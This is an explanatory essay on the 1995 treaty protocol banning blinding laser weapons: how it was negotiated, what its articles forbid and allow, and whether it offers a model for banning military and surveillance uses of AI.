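# Banning a use of AI when the technology cannot be controlled: the blinding laser precedent

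## What does it mean to ban a use and leave the technology alone?

A use ban forbids using a technology in a particular way or for a particular purpose, but does not forbid anyone to make or own it. A well-known example in the law of war is the treaty against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it at a conference in Vienna on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. It is called Protocol IV because it is the fourth protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty whose protocols each deal with one kind of weapon. Lasers in general stayed legal to build, own and take into battle.

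Some governments and campaigners want rules like the ban on blinding lasers for certain uses of artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that nobody can now withdraw from circulation. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what sort of rule the laser ban is, which is not obvious because lasers that armies use for other purposes can also blind. Armies use lasers to measure the distance to a target and to mark it for guided munitions. *Laser Eye Injuries in Military Occupations* (Harris, Lincoln and colleagues, 2003) explains that the cornea and lens concentrate an incoming beam more than ten thousandfold onto the retina. A rangefinder can therefore burn the retina of someone hundreds of metres away, or farther if the person is looking through binoculars. In one case the paper describes, a 19-year-old American soldier wrongly thought his rangefinder was malfunctioning, held it at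 arm's length, looked into the beam opening and pressed the switch. Eighteen months later, the central vision in his right eye was only good enough for counting fingers.

Tank rangefinders can also blind people. *Macular injury resulting from a high-powered tank laser telemetry device* describes the high-powered laser as an essential part of a modern rangefinder and reports three patients whose eyes were injured when another person deliberately pointed the unit at them. One was left with a permanent scar at the centre of the retina and another with a hole there. Any army with modern tanks already owns equipment that can blind, and in 1995 states banned laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness while keeping this equipment.

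### Where a rule can apply

States have tried to write rules for each stage a weapon passes through before anyone fires it, and the earliest stage is research. In the 1920s the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, considered asking scientists everywhere to publish their discoveries about poison gas, so that no state could benefit from secrecy. Zanders (2025) recounts in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the League's committee on intellectual cooperation could suggest no way to get scientists to do this, and the commission in charge concluded that the appeal would serve no purpose.

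The next stage is development, and parties to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop biological weapons. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles dealt with production, forbidding Germany to manufacture chemical weapons. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty restricted possession by limiting the large warships that the main naval powers could keep. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985, covers transfer, and its members restrict exports of the technology for making chemical and biological weapons. The last stage is use. The Hague Declaration of 1899 barred soldiers from firing bullets that expand in the body, but police forces and private gun owners still fire them, as Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*.

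A development control limits who may research, build or obtain a technology. The most familiar example is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to keep the technology behind nuclear weapons from spreading. Such controls stop a danger early, but they also restrict everyone who wants the technology for other purposes. A use ban doesn't restrict them, but a state can obey the ban in peacetime while holding everything it would need to break it in war.

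### Three forms of rule

The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbids only the use of poison gas and germs in war. A party may research, manufacture and stockpile gas without breaking the protocol, as long as its forces don't release it on an enemy. Zanders traces this form to an argument at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–1922. A subcommittee there agreed that research into new gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised", and that industry used several war gases so widely that nobody could restrict their manufacture. It concluded that the only practicable rule was to protect cities and other large groups of non-combatants, which left armies free to gas one another. The American delegation rejected that conclusion and proposed banning all use of gas, accepting in effect that a state may be able to forbid the use of a thing even if it cannot stop its manufacture. The other powers agreed,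 but the resulting treaty never took effect because France objected to its provisions on submarines.

In 1925 the United States tried to impose limits at the transfer stage instead. At a conference on the arms trade in Geneva, Congressman Theodore Burton proposed a ban on exporting war gases. Delegates replied that this would leave the producing powers with gas and everyone else without it, and General Alberto de Marinis of Italy argued that a ban on trade mattered far less than a shared commitment not to wage chemical war. The conference adopted a ban on use in a separate protocol, which had 146 parties by April 2025. Part of the appeal is that a promise not to use gas places no greater burden on a country with no chemical industry than on one with a large industry.

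But the parties made that promise only to one another. Many added reservations saying it would no longer bind them towards any state whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke it. A government could therefore lawfully stockpile gas for retaliation. This kind of restraint depends on each side expecting the other to answer a breach in kind.

Later treaties on the same weapons extended the ban to development and production without outlawing chemistry or biology. They used the general purpose criterion, which classifies a substance as a weapon according to the holder's purpose. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention covers all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical attack and domestic policing, according to the text published by the Organisation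 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical need not be on any list to fall under the ban, so new poisons are covered as soon as they are invented.

PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* gives the example of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of pen ink that can also be used to make mustard gas. A drum of it in an ink factory is a commercial supply, but the same drum is a chemical weapon in a plant that fills artillery shells with mustard gas, even if nobody has yet been harmed with it. Because inspectors cannot read intentions, the Chemical Weapons Convention also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the peaceful purpose its holder declares, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency. An ink maker with enough thiodiglycol for a century of pens would have to explain the quantity.

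The Biological Weapons Convention works the same way, with an exemption for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", but it has no inspectors. It bans possession but does not expressly ban use, which is the only thing the Geneva Protocol bans. Its parties have since declared that use would also breach it, because nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it.

A conditional rule allows a weapon in some circumstances and forbids it in others. The CCW's Protocol III, on incendiary weapons, is typical. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Historical overview of international humanitarian law and weapons rules*, it prohibits dropping them from aircraft on populated areas, but permits launching them from the ground if the attacker takes precautions to limit harm to civilians. The effect on victims may be much the same either way. Natalie Nunn,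 a legal consultant writing in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* (2026), notes that the protocol covers only munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and that states have argued ever since over which munitions with incendiary effects fall outside that definition. Scharre and Lamberth, who compared attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present, found that complete bans have mostly lasted, while rules allowing a weapon against some targets but not others have tended to break down in war.

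Protocol IV is mainly a ban on use. It prohibits parties from using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, and from transferring them to anyone. It does not prohibit researching, producing or stockpiling them. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it also has no provision for verification, meaning a way for parties to check whether the others are complying. The negotiators deliberately left out a ban on production. Doswald-Beck, who was deputy head of the legal division at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reports in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that ten states wanted one. Four spoke against it, arguing that it would require verification measures the conference had no time to negotiate. The ban on transfer was included because Austria stressed the danger that a party might pass the weapon to a state outside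 the treaty, which might then use it.

Protocol IV resembles the general purpose criterion in that it defines the forbidden weapon by what its designers meant it to do. This makes the protocol somewhat hard to classify. It looks like a total ban on lasers built to blind, since it permits them in no circumstances, but more like a condition on lasers as a class, since it forbids one purpose and allows nearly everything else. Scharre and Lamberth credit the ban's success partly to its clarity, but they also observe that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look simple because they move the complications into the definitions. The laser ban does something similar, and anyone drafting a ban on a use of AI would also have to choose whether to put the complications in the rule or in the definitions.

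### The law behind a weapons ban

The law of war starts from the principle that the fighting parties' choice of weapons is limited. It forbids weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. It also forbids superfluous injury, meaning harm to soldiers beyond what it takes to put them out of action. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 applied this idea to small explosive projectiles, and the Hague Convention of 1899 turned it into a general rule. The CCW's Protocol I is a simple example. It prohibits weapons whose main effect is to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because an ordinary fragment disables a soldier just as well and an undetectable one only makes the wound harder to treat.

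Blinding lasers were a harder case because they are accurate and do not kill. Doswald-Beck recalls that officials readily accepted the need to protect civilians but doubted that the law limited the injuries soldiers could inflict on one another in combat. Opponents of a ban asked whether it was not better to be blinded than killed. Experts consulted by the ICRC in 1991 disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding with lasers, though the great majority favoured a specific treaty. This disagreement explains why states adopt specific bans. Under a general rule, each government judges its own weapons and seldom finds them unlawful.

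Campaigners for new bans also invoke the Martens Clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague conference of 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience protect people even where no treaty applies. Lawyers disagree about its force. Some think widespread revulsion can make a weapon unlawful without a treaty, while others think the clause means only that the absence of a treaty is not permission. The clause appeals to campaigners for preemptive bans, which states adopt before a weapon is in wide use, because there is little state practice yet to cite.

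States have most often turned such arguments into treaty text through the CCW. The convention itself contains only general provisions, such as those on entry into force and amendment, and the substantive rules are in its protocols. States adopted three protocols in 1980, on undetectable fragments, mines and incendiary weapons, and designed the convention so that they could add others as new weapons appeared. They added Protocol IV in 1995 and a fifth, on explosives left behind after a war, in 2003. The convention now has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

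The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decides by consensus, which means that a text passes only if no party formally objects. Earlier law-of-war conferences mostly decided by majority; the CCW adopted consensus from Cold War arms control, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. One argument for consensus is that any rule passed this way has the assent of the states with the most advanced weapons. But a single government can block a rule that nearly all the others want. In 1996 the parties could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada started separate negotiations that produced the Mine Ban Treaty a year later, without several of the largest military powers. Nunn thinks consensus can make the CCW a ceiling on regulation, set by the most reluctant states.

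The latest example concerns AI. In November 2026 the CCW's review conference failed to open treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

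### The three uses of AI

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Many proposals would ban autonomous weapons that attack people without "meaningful human control", a disputed standard for how much a person must understand and decide before a weapon applies force. The parts are easy to get because small drones, cameras and object-recognition software are all ordinary commercial goods.

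A second candidate for a ban is the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are scarce and closely guarded, but the kind of AI model that could assess a missile warning or recommend a response is one that companies sell to offices for analysing documents and data.

Governments also use AI to watch and coerce their own people, and the technology for this is even more widely available. The face recognition that picks a protester out of a crowd also unlocks phones, and the language models that could sort through a population's messages already sort customer complaints.

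Such technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, or both accepted and forbidden ones. Scharre and Lamberth compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and think a general pledge of "no AI" in war is about as workable as a pledge of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. But they do not conclude that limits are hopeless. States did agree on rules for particular products of industrial chemistry, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, without having to restrict civilian chemistry. The obstacles they see are that many states must comply when a technology is widely available, and that the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses of AI may be hard to draw.

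The laser precedent fits autonomous weapons best, AI in nuclear command less well, and surveillance least. An autonomous weapon that attacks people is a weapon in the ordinary sense, and states are already discussing it under the CCW. AI in a nuclear command system injures nobody by itself, and the objection to it is about who makes the decision, so the rule on superfluous injury has little bearing. The law of war governs armed conflict and does not cover a government watching its own people in peacetime, so a ban on that use would have to start from human rights law.

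## How did states come to ban blinding lasers in advance?

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, as Arkin (1995) recounts in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. A few states raised the subject again during the 1978–1980 talks that produced the CCW, then dropped it for lack of support.

In October 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at the International Conference of the Red Cross, where governments meet the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations. In their draft, they noted that armies might use lasers to blind soldiers permanently and suggested that existing law might already forbid this. A few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the wording. Doswald-Beck writes that there was little discussion because most of the other states had not heard of the weapons and thought they were science fiction. Governments knew about American plans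 for lasers in space, but not about lasers for use against infantry. In the end, the conference only asked governments to take great care in developing new weapons. Sweden proposed a ban on using lasers against people at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, but other states were again indifferent. Two further attempts at UN disarmament meetings in 1988 failed.

Armed forces were already working on such weapons. American companies won contracts for laser weapons on attack helicopters in 1975 and 1976, according to Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, and Britain put the Laser Dazzle Sight on warships in the early 1980s. In August 1989, the Los Angeles Times article *Army Reportedly Set to Test Secret Battlefield Laser* reported that the US Army would soon field-test Stingray, a vehicle-mounted laser for blinding gun sights that could also damage soldiers' eyes. American officials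 worried about similar Soviet work, and in 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned the possible development of Soviet blinding lasers.

American military lawyers nevertheless maintained that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. In a memorandum of September 1988, reproduced in the ICRC's *United States, Memorandum of Law* (1988), they reasoned that the law lets soldiers kill one another and that bullets and shell fragments also destroy eyes. Since those weapons frequently kill as well, the lawyers judged a laser injury "more humane". They added that US government disability tables treat permanent blindness as equal to other permanent disabilities. They also thought a ban would contradict itself, because a soldier aiming a laser at a tank could lawfully blind the men riding on it but would commit a crime by aiming it at a man walking ten metres away.

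The lawyers even cited Sweden's failed proposals as evidence that blinding was lawful. They argued that nobody would need a new rule if the law already prohibited blinding, and that states had repeatedly declined to make one. By this reasoning, each failed proposal made blinding look a little more lawful, so raising the subject again without more support carried some risk.

### The expert meetings of 1989 to 1991

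After the 1986 conference, ICRC staff looked for evidence and found articles in military journals about lasers intended to blind soldiers. In June 1989 the ICRC brought together weapons specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers to ask whether manufacturers were likely to make the weapons on any scale, whether the weapons would usually blind people, whether the law already forbade this, and whether a treaty was possible or desirable. The participants recommended further study, and three more meetings followed.

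The second meeting, in May and June 1990, was for specialists in lasers and their effects on the eye. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), medical experts estimated in 1990 that between a quarter and a half of soldiers who went into battle without eye protection would suffer laser damage that impaired their sight. Goggles offered limited help because they block only particular wavelengths, and designers can build lasers that fire at several.

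The ICRC convened the third meeting, in November 1990, largely to answer the objection that it is better to be blinded than killed. Surgeons, psychiatrists and other doctors with experience of war injuries reviewed statistics on battle wounds and compared the physical and psychological effects of different disabilities. The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch later used similar medical work to argue that blindness is an exceptionally severe wound. By one estimate, half of those wounded in modern war return to duty within fifty days, whereas laser blindness is permanent. It affects almost everything a person does, including moving around and reading, and rehabilitation does not always succeed.

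This shows that blindness is worse than most wounds, but not that it is worse than death. Campaigners therefore also questioned whether blinding would save anyone's life. Human Rights Watch argued that armies wanted lasers to make killing easier, and that a soldier who had lost his sight would probably be shot next. Nobody could test this prediction, because no army had used the weapons in quantity. But the most advanced American model clipped onto an M16 rifle, so a soldier who blinded someone would already have a rifle pointed at the victim. The argument that blinding is better than killing is stronger where troops want to stop a person without killing, as on a peacekeeping mission, and by the mid-1990s American supporters of the weapons were promoting them mainly for such missions.

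The fourth meeting, in April 1991, brought in government officials. Thirty-seven of them, from 22 countries, attended in a personal capacity, along with six of the scientists from the earlier meetings. Although they were split over existing law, most of them recommended a new CCW protocol. This was probably the most useful outcome available, because a government could support a new protocol without first conceding that its lawyers had been wrong.

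Progress then stalled. The ICRC drafted a resolution to condemn blinding as a method of warfare at the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the conference did not take place until 1995. In the meantime the ICRC published the findings of all four meetings in one volume and sent it to every state. Few governments saw an urgent need to act on a weapon they had never encountered, and many were unwilling on principle to add to the law of war.

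### A place at a landmine conference

Campaigners got their opportunity from a review of the CCW that was called to deal with landmines. France asked the UN Secretary-General in February 1993 to call a review conference, and 29 of the convention's parties wrote to him in support that December. They wanted to tighten the protocol on mines, which had failed to protect civilians, and their letter did not mention lasers. But Sweden had pressed persistently for some way to bring in another weapon, and the letter allowed the experts preparing the conference to consider other proposals relating to the convention's "existing or future Protocols" once they had made significant progress on mines.

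Those experts met four times between February 1994 and January 1995, and first discussed possible new protocols at their third meeting, in August 1994. Sweden and the ICRC each submitted a text on lasers. Of the 13 countries that spoke, 12 approved of a ban on using lasers to blind, among them Russia, Germany, Iran and Cuba. Many of them stressed that the wording must protect ordinary military lasers such as rangefinders.

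The organisers had planned only three meetings but added a fourth because the talks on mines were going slowly. The only real negotiation on lasers before the conference took place at that extra meeting, in two sessions on 13 and 17 January 1995. By then 25 countries supported a protocol, including France and Britain, although both worried that under the draft, soldiers who used lasers for other purposes might be accused of deliberate blinding.

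The United States was the only country to declare that it opposed any protocol. Its delegate, the State Department lawyer Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties a protocol would cause for legitimate battlefield lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits". President Clinton also argued, in a February letter to members of Congress, that time spent on lasers would distract from the more important problem of landmines.

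A ban was not assured, even with twenty-five supporters and only one declared opponent, because the review conference was likely to require consensus. The opponent had the largest known laser weapons programme, and China had not yet said whether it would support a ban.

### How indifference turned into agreement

The ICRC had meanwhile started a public campaign. In September 1994 it issued an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also prepared answers to the usual objections, including the claim that a ban would interfere with other military lasers. Its delegates visited governments, and national Red Cross societies lobbied politicians at home. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' organisations joined the campaign. In 1995 the European Parliament, the Organization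 of African Unity and the Inter-Parliamentary Union each endorsed a ban in a resolution mainly about landmines.

Carnahan (1996), a former US Air Force lawyer, criticised the campaign in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*. Carnahan notes that in May 1995 the ICRC publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as illegal for the first time in its history. Carnahan thought it had chosen a poor case, because the rule on superfluous injury weighs suffering against military advantage, so a sufficiently useful weapon may lawfully cause terrible wounds. Carnahan also complained that the brochure made any soldier carrying a portable laser look suspect. The legal argument is serious, but it depends on the weapon being useful.

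In spring 1995 the Chinese state arms company Norinco exhibited its ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. According to the sales leaflet, one of its main applications was to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy, especially one aiming through an optical instrument. Norinco's specifications gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye, and up to five for the eye of someone looking through a seven-power sight. Norinco openly advertised eye injury, whereas most governments working on such lasers described them as devices for disabling sensors.

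The American equivalent was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), the device that clipped onto an M16. It could burn a retina from about 900 metres, though the Army described it as a means of finding and jamming enemy optical equipment. If the target was using binoculars, they would magnify the beam into his eyes and remain intact. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 at $85,000 to $100,000 each and wanted approval for production by June 1995.

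Doswald-Beck credits these two devices with ending the indifference of many ministries, which had assumed that such weapons were far off or would never appear. The devices also made it hard to believe that only a few rich armies would have such weapons. The campaign's timing was lucky, because the weapons were real enough to alarm governments but armies did not yet depend on them.

The American programme also had critics at home. In May Human Rights Watch (1995) published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, several previously unknown to the public, and called on the Pentagon to cancel such work. It had used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Army's 1994 legal review of the LCMS. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had already written to the administration in favour of a ban, and on 31 July a letter from 51 members of Congress urged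 Defense Secretary William Perry to prohibit deliberate blinding with lasers.

The Pentagon began reviewing its policy. Doswald-Beck attributes the review to the Human Rights Watch report, the press coverage that followed and further approaches by the ICRC. Arkin also points to an episode earlier in 1995, when American forces took experimental lasers to Somalia to help cover the withdrawal of UN troops and their commander, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, forbade his men to dazzle anyone with them. Arkin writes that officials argued over the policy intensely and often emotionally through the summer.

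### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

On 31 August 1995 the Army awarded the first production contract for the LCMS. Human Rights Watch reported an order of fifty weapons for $16.8 million, including training units, while *Army Halts Work on Lasers That Blind* (1995), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, reported twenty for $12 million. On 1 September Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations to ban their use. He and General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had personally agreed on the change.

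One reason was that few commanders wanted the weapons. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare, and no programme whose declared mission was to blind permanently. Jan Lodal, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said many people were uncomfortable with blinding, "whether legal or not", and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements". Clinton later told the Senate, in the White House's *Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (1997), that American forces did not need blinding lasers.

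The programme's record supports this. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on research and testing without fully fielding a laser weapon. It had sent Stingray and a hand-held laser, Dazer, to the Gulf War but never used them. A soldier firing a laser cannot easily tell whether he has hit anything, whereas a machine-gunner can usually see where his shots land. In July 1995 the Army admitted that it had not worked out tactics for laser weapons. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* quotes no officer defending the LCMS. It reports that the Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon said the weapon was of little real value and that its backpack left a soldier unable to carry anything else. Bacon had a decision to justify by then, but Zinni had already refused to let his men dazzle people with the lasers they had available.

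A second reason was fear that the weapons would spread. The ICRC's experts argued in 1990 and 1991 that this was inevitable because blinding lasers were light and easy to transport. They expected the rich countries' monopoly to last 20 or 30 years at most. At the Vienna conference the ICRC said that such weapons would "cost no more than an ordinary rifle", and UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali warned of what terrorists might do with them, as Human Rights Watch recalled in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). Japanese newspapers had recently reported that Aum Supreme Truth, the cult behind the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had planned to attack the city's police headquarters with some kind of laser, but the laser broke down.

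Pentagon planners had similar worries. In an electronic warfare plan for the 1996 fiscal year, which Peters quotes, they counted thirty countries using lasers for military purposes and warned that many low-energy commercial lasers could endanger the naked eye at up to three nautical miles (about 5.5 kilometres). They believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in turning commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. American soldiers were vulnerable because they relied heavily on binoculars and other optical instruments. Marine Corps planners wrote that laser attacks could deny their troops "the ability to look directly toward the enemy".

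Perry's department presented the reversal partly in these terms. In October, Bacon explained it by citing "an opportunity to stop a proliferation of a new and dangerous weapon". Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Clinton in December 1996 that the protocol would deal with the risk "before such weapons become commonplace".

It is hard to say how cheap the weapons would have become. The ICRC's comparison with a rifle was a forecast, and the LCMS cost at least $85,000. Human Rights Watch also feared rapid proliferation, but acknowledged that cost and weight were still obstacles. The American planners, however, were worried about adapted commercial lasers, which were simpler than the LCMS. A ban on using and transferring purpose-built weapons does little to restrict access to commercial lasers. At most it makes armies less likely to adopt blinding as a tactic and companies less likely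 to build weapons for it.

American policy seems to have changed in 1995 because the fear of proliferation now came with a judgement that the weapon was of little use. Fear alone doesn't explain the change, because it had led the Marines to want a laser weapon of their own to counter the enemy's. They ranked it fourteenth among 29 types of equipment they needed for close combat. American officials had also been warning about Soviet lasers since the late 1970s without accepting any limit on their own. A government gives up little by renouncing a weapon it considers of little use, and gains something if the renunciation persuades others to do without it.

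The ban also helped protect the lasers the United States valued. Perry's announcement called laser systems "absolutely vital to our modern military" and emphasized their use in finding targets and guiding weapons. When Christopher recommended the protocol to Clinton, he listed as an advantage that it would clarify the legitimacy of other battlefield lasers. Matheson had opposed a protocol in January because it might endanger those lasers, so a text that expressly allowed them removed his main objection.

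Congress and the campaigners put pressure on the Pentagon and probably influenced the timing of Perry's announcement, which came three weeks before the Vienna conference was due to open. The Pentagon did not concede that blinding had been illegal. Human Rights Watch suspected that officials had written the new policy to spare existing programmes, and the Army did say at first that it would go ahead with the LCMS. On 5 October Perry's deputy, John White, ordered the Army to stop. General Ronald Griffith, the Army's vice chief of staff, complied, but insisted in writing that the weapon was "fully consistent" with Pentagon policy and the law of war.

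### Four half-days in Vienna

The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. Ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, who chaired the committee on lasers, wanted to finish quickly because most delegations had come to talk about mines. He set aside four half-day sessions, on 26 and 29 September and 3 and 5 October. By the time the committee met, 37 states were on record in favour of a ban. Hoffmann and several governments had encouraged China beforehand to support a ban, and at the first session its representative said China was ready to negotiate.

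The committee worked from the draft the experts had forwarded in January and a longer one from Austria. Delegates spent much of their time on how to prohibit deliberate blinding without exposing soldiers who used laser rangefinders to war crimes charges. On the evening of 3 October, a small group of the states most concerned settled the main wording and presented it as the only possible compromise. Nobody contested it on 5 October. Fifteen states put their support for the protocol on record, and many governments added that they had wanted something stricter.

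Austria had proposed that parties consult one another over any problem in applying the protocol, and India strongly supported the idea. Doswald-Beck writes that other states did not really oppose it, but the committee ran out of time. The short timetable also had an advantage, since it left officials in Washington little time to abandon the new American position. The Army was still defending the LCMS as lawful on the day the committee finished.

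The committee approved the text on 6 October, and the full conference of 44 states adopted it by consensus a week later. It was the only agreement of the session, because the negotiations on landmines had broken down. The Chinese delegate welcomed the ban as the first time in history that states had outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it. Doswald-Beck made the narrower claim that it was the first time since the 1868 ban on small exploding bullets. Even that may not be quite right, because American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and the British navy had briefly carried its dazzle sight. But as far as anyone outside the armies knew, no country had put blinding lasers into full-scale production or issued them to its forces in significant numbers.

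## What does the laser protocol forbid, and what does it allow?

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) has four articles totaling fewer than 200 words. Article 1 bans the use and transfer of laser weapons designed to blind. Article 2 requires states to take care with every military laser, Article 3 exempts blinding that happens as a side effect, and Article 4 defines blindness. Much of the wording is a compromise between governments that wanted to outlaw blinding people with lasers and governments that wanted to keep their rangefinders and target markers lawful.

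As Doswald-Beck explains, the ICRC had wanted a wider rule that banned the practice of blinding, not just one type of weapon. The text it submitted in August 1994 began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited" and added that nobody could use laser weapons against people's eyesight. The first sentence would have covered devices not yet invented. In January 1995, several governments told the ICRC that they could accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not a general ban on blinding.

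The chairman of the expert meetings then circulated a draft that forbade using laser beams against people's eyesight as a method of warfare, forbade lasers "primarily designed" to blind, and excused incidental blinding. In Vienna, the ban on lasers designed to blind became Article 1, and the ban on using lasers against eyesight became the much weaker Article 2.

### Article 1: the forbidden weapon

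The American delegation proposed the wording of Perry's September announcement, including the phrases "specifically designed" and "unenhanced vision". Other delegates found both unclear. The Americans explained that unenhanced vision meant the naked eye, or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. They had chosen the term so that the ban would not cover lasers that attack optical equipment.

The word "specifically" caused more trouble, because several of the new lasers could be used against both equipment and eyes. France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily", which would have exempted a weapon if blinding was a secondary purpose. The United States, until recently the only declared opponent of a protocol, read the word most strictly. Its delegates said several times that it covered a laser even if blinding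 people was only one of its functions.

The ICRC's delegate argued that a ban should not depend on a word that was ambiguous and would be hard to translate, and urged the conference to write the American meaning into the text. After consulting their capitals, the governments concerned agreed. Article 1 therefore covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The French reading would have made Norinco's ZM-87 lawful because the company also advertised it as a weapon against electronic sensors, but under the adopted text that second function does not exempt it.

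Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer such weapons to "any State or non-State entity", which includes armed groups and other parties to the protocol. Some delegations had resisted adding a transfer ban to an already difficult negotiation, and on 3 October it was still unclear whether the final text would include one. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, calls the protocol the first agreement to outlaw both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

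The protocol does not ban production, although the experts' draft had included it in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates have not agreed on. Four states objected that a production ban would be hard to verify. Hoffmann shared their doubts and thought the inspections would have to be intrusive. This objection was not conclusive, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans production and has no inspectors. But governments would have learned little about one another's laboratories from an unverified ban.

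The ten states that favoured a production ban had the committee record that they wanted to return to the subject at a later conference. All the parties also declared that they recognised the need for a "total prohibition" of blinding laser weapons. US Defense Secretary William Perry told Congress in May 1996 that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using". This was American policy, and a later secretary could change it without breaking the treaty.

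### Article 2: from a prohibition to a duty of care

The experts' draft would have forbidden soldiers to deliberately blind people with any laser, even one designed for another purpose. It excused incidental blinding, but Britain and the United States still feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident could be charged with war crimes, and they wanted the obligation to fall on the state. Britain added that it would have to restrict its ordinary use of lasers to avoid such charges, which would make its other weapons less accurate. The German delegation replied that the conference should worry about potential victims of blinding rather than potential war criminals.

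On 29 September Germany nevertheless proposed a compromise, a ban on ordering the use of lasers to blind people permanently, or fighting on that basis, modelled on the existing rule against ordering that there be no survivors. Some delegates pointed out that soldiers give orders too, so the change would not remove their personal liability. Others disliked having to prove intent, although Hoffmann and the ICRC noted that criminal law and the law of war already contain many offences that depend on intent. China thought the German text too lenient because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative.

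The United States also rejected the phrase "method of warfare", which it considered ambiguous and which had caused it difficulty over the Chemical Weapons Convention. Peters finds this hard to believe, since the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions has a section on methods and means of warfare. According to Doswald-Beck, most states would have accepted the phrase, but the conference needed the agreement of the few that would not.

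On 3 October a working group led by a Bulgarian delegate suggested that states instruct their forces to use lasers "in accordance with their normal function". Sweden thought this too vague and asked for an informal meeting, which settled the final text that evening. The final text requires states to take "all feasible precautions", including training their forces, to avoid causing permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. Doswald-Beck believes the idea of feasible precautions came from the Dutch.

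Article 2 is broader than Article 1 because it applies to all laser systems, including those that are not weapons. It is also weaker, because it places a duty on governments and does not expressly forbid a soldier to do anything. Doswald-Beck infers that commanders may not order their troops to blind people, since such an order is incompatible with taking precautions against blindness. Mexico, Ecuador and Iran went further and declared at the end of the talks that the protocol prohibited deliberate blinding. The American delegation objected to such statements.

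On 1 November 1995 a US Army legal memorandum argued that the conference had not made it illegal to blind an individual enemy soldier with a laser, because the parties had meant to prohibit only mass blinding. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans wrote to Perry that this interpretation would make the protocol "meaningless". In May 1996 Perry agreed with them that the protocol also prohibited using purpose-built blinding lasers against individuals. But his reply dealt with weapons specifically designed to blind, and did not clearly settle whether the protocol also forbids a soldier to deliberately aim a rangefinder at someone's eyes. The experts' draft would have answered that question.

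### Article 3: side effects and binoculars

Even the ban's earliest supporters accepted that some blinding would be lawful. In a 1988 memorandum reproduced by the ICRC, American Army lawyers noted that Sweden had just acknowledged that rangefinding, temporary flash effects and incidental blinding were legal. Article 3 of the protocol exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers. Doswald-Beck compares this exemption to the rules on bombardment, under which an attacker may not aim at civilians but may harm some of them while attacking a military target, provided he takes precautions.

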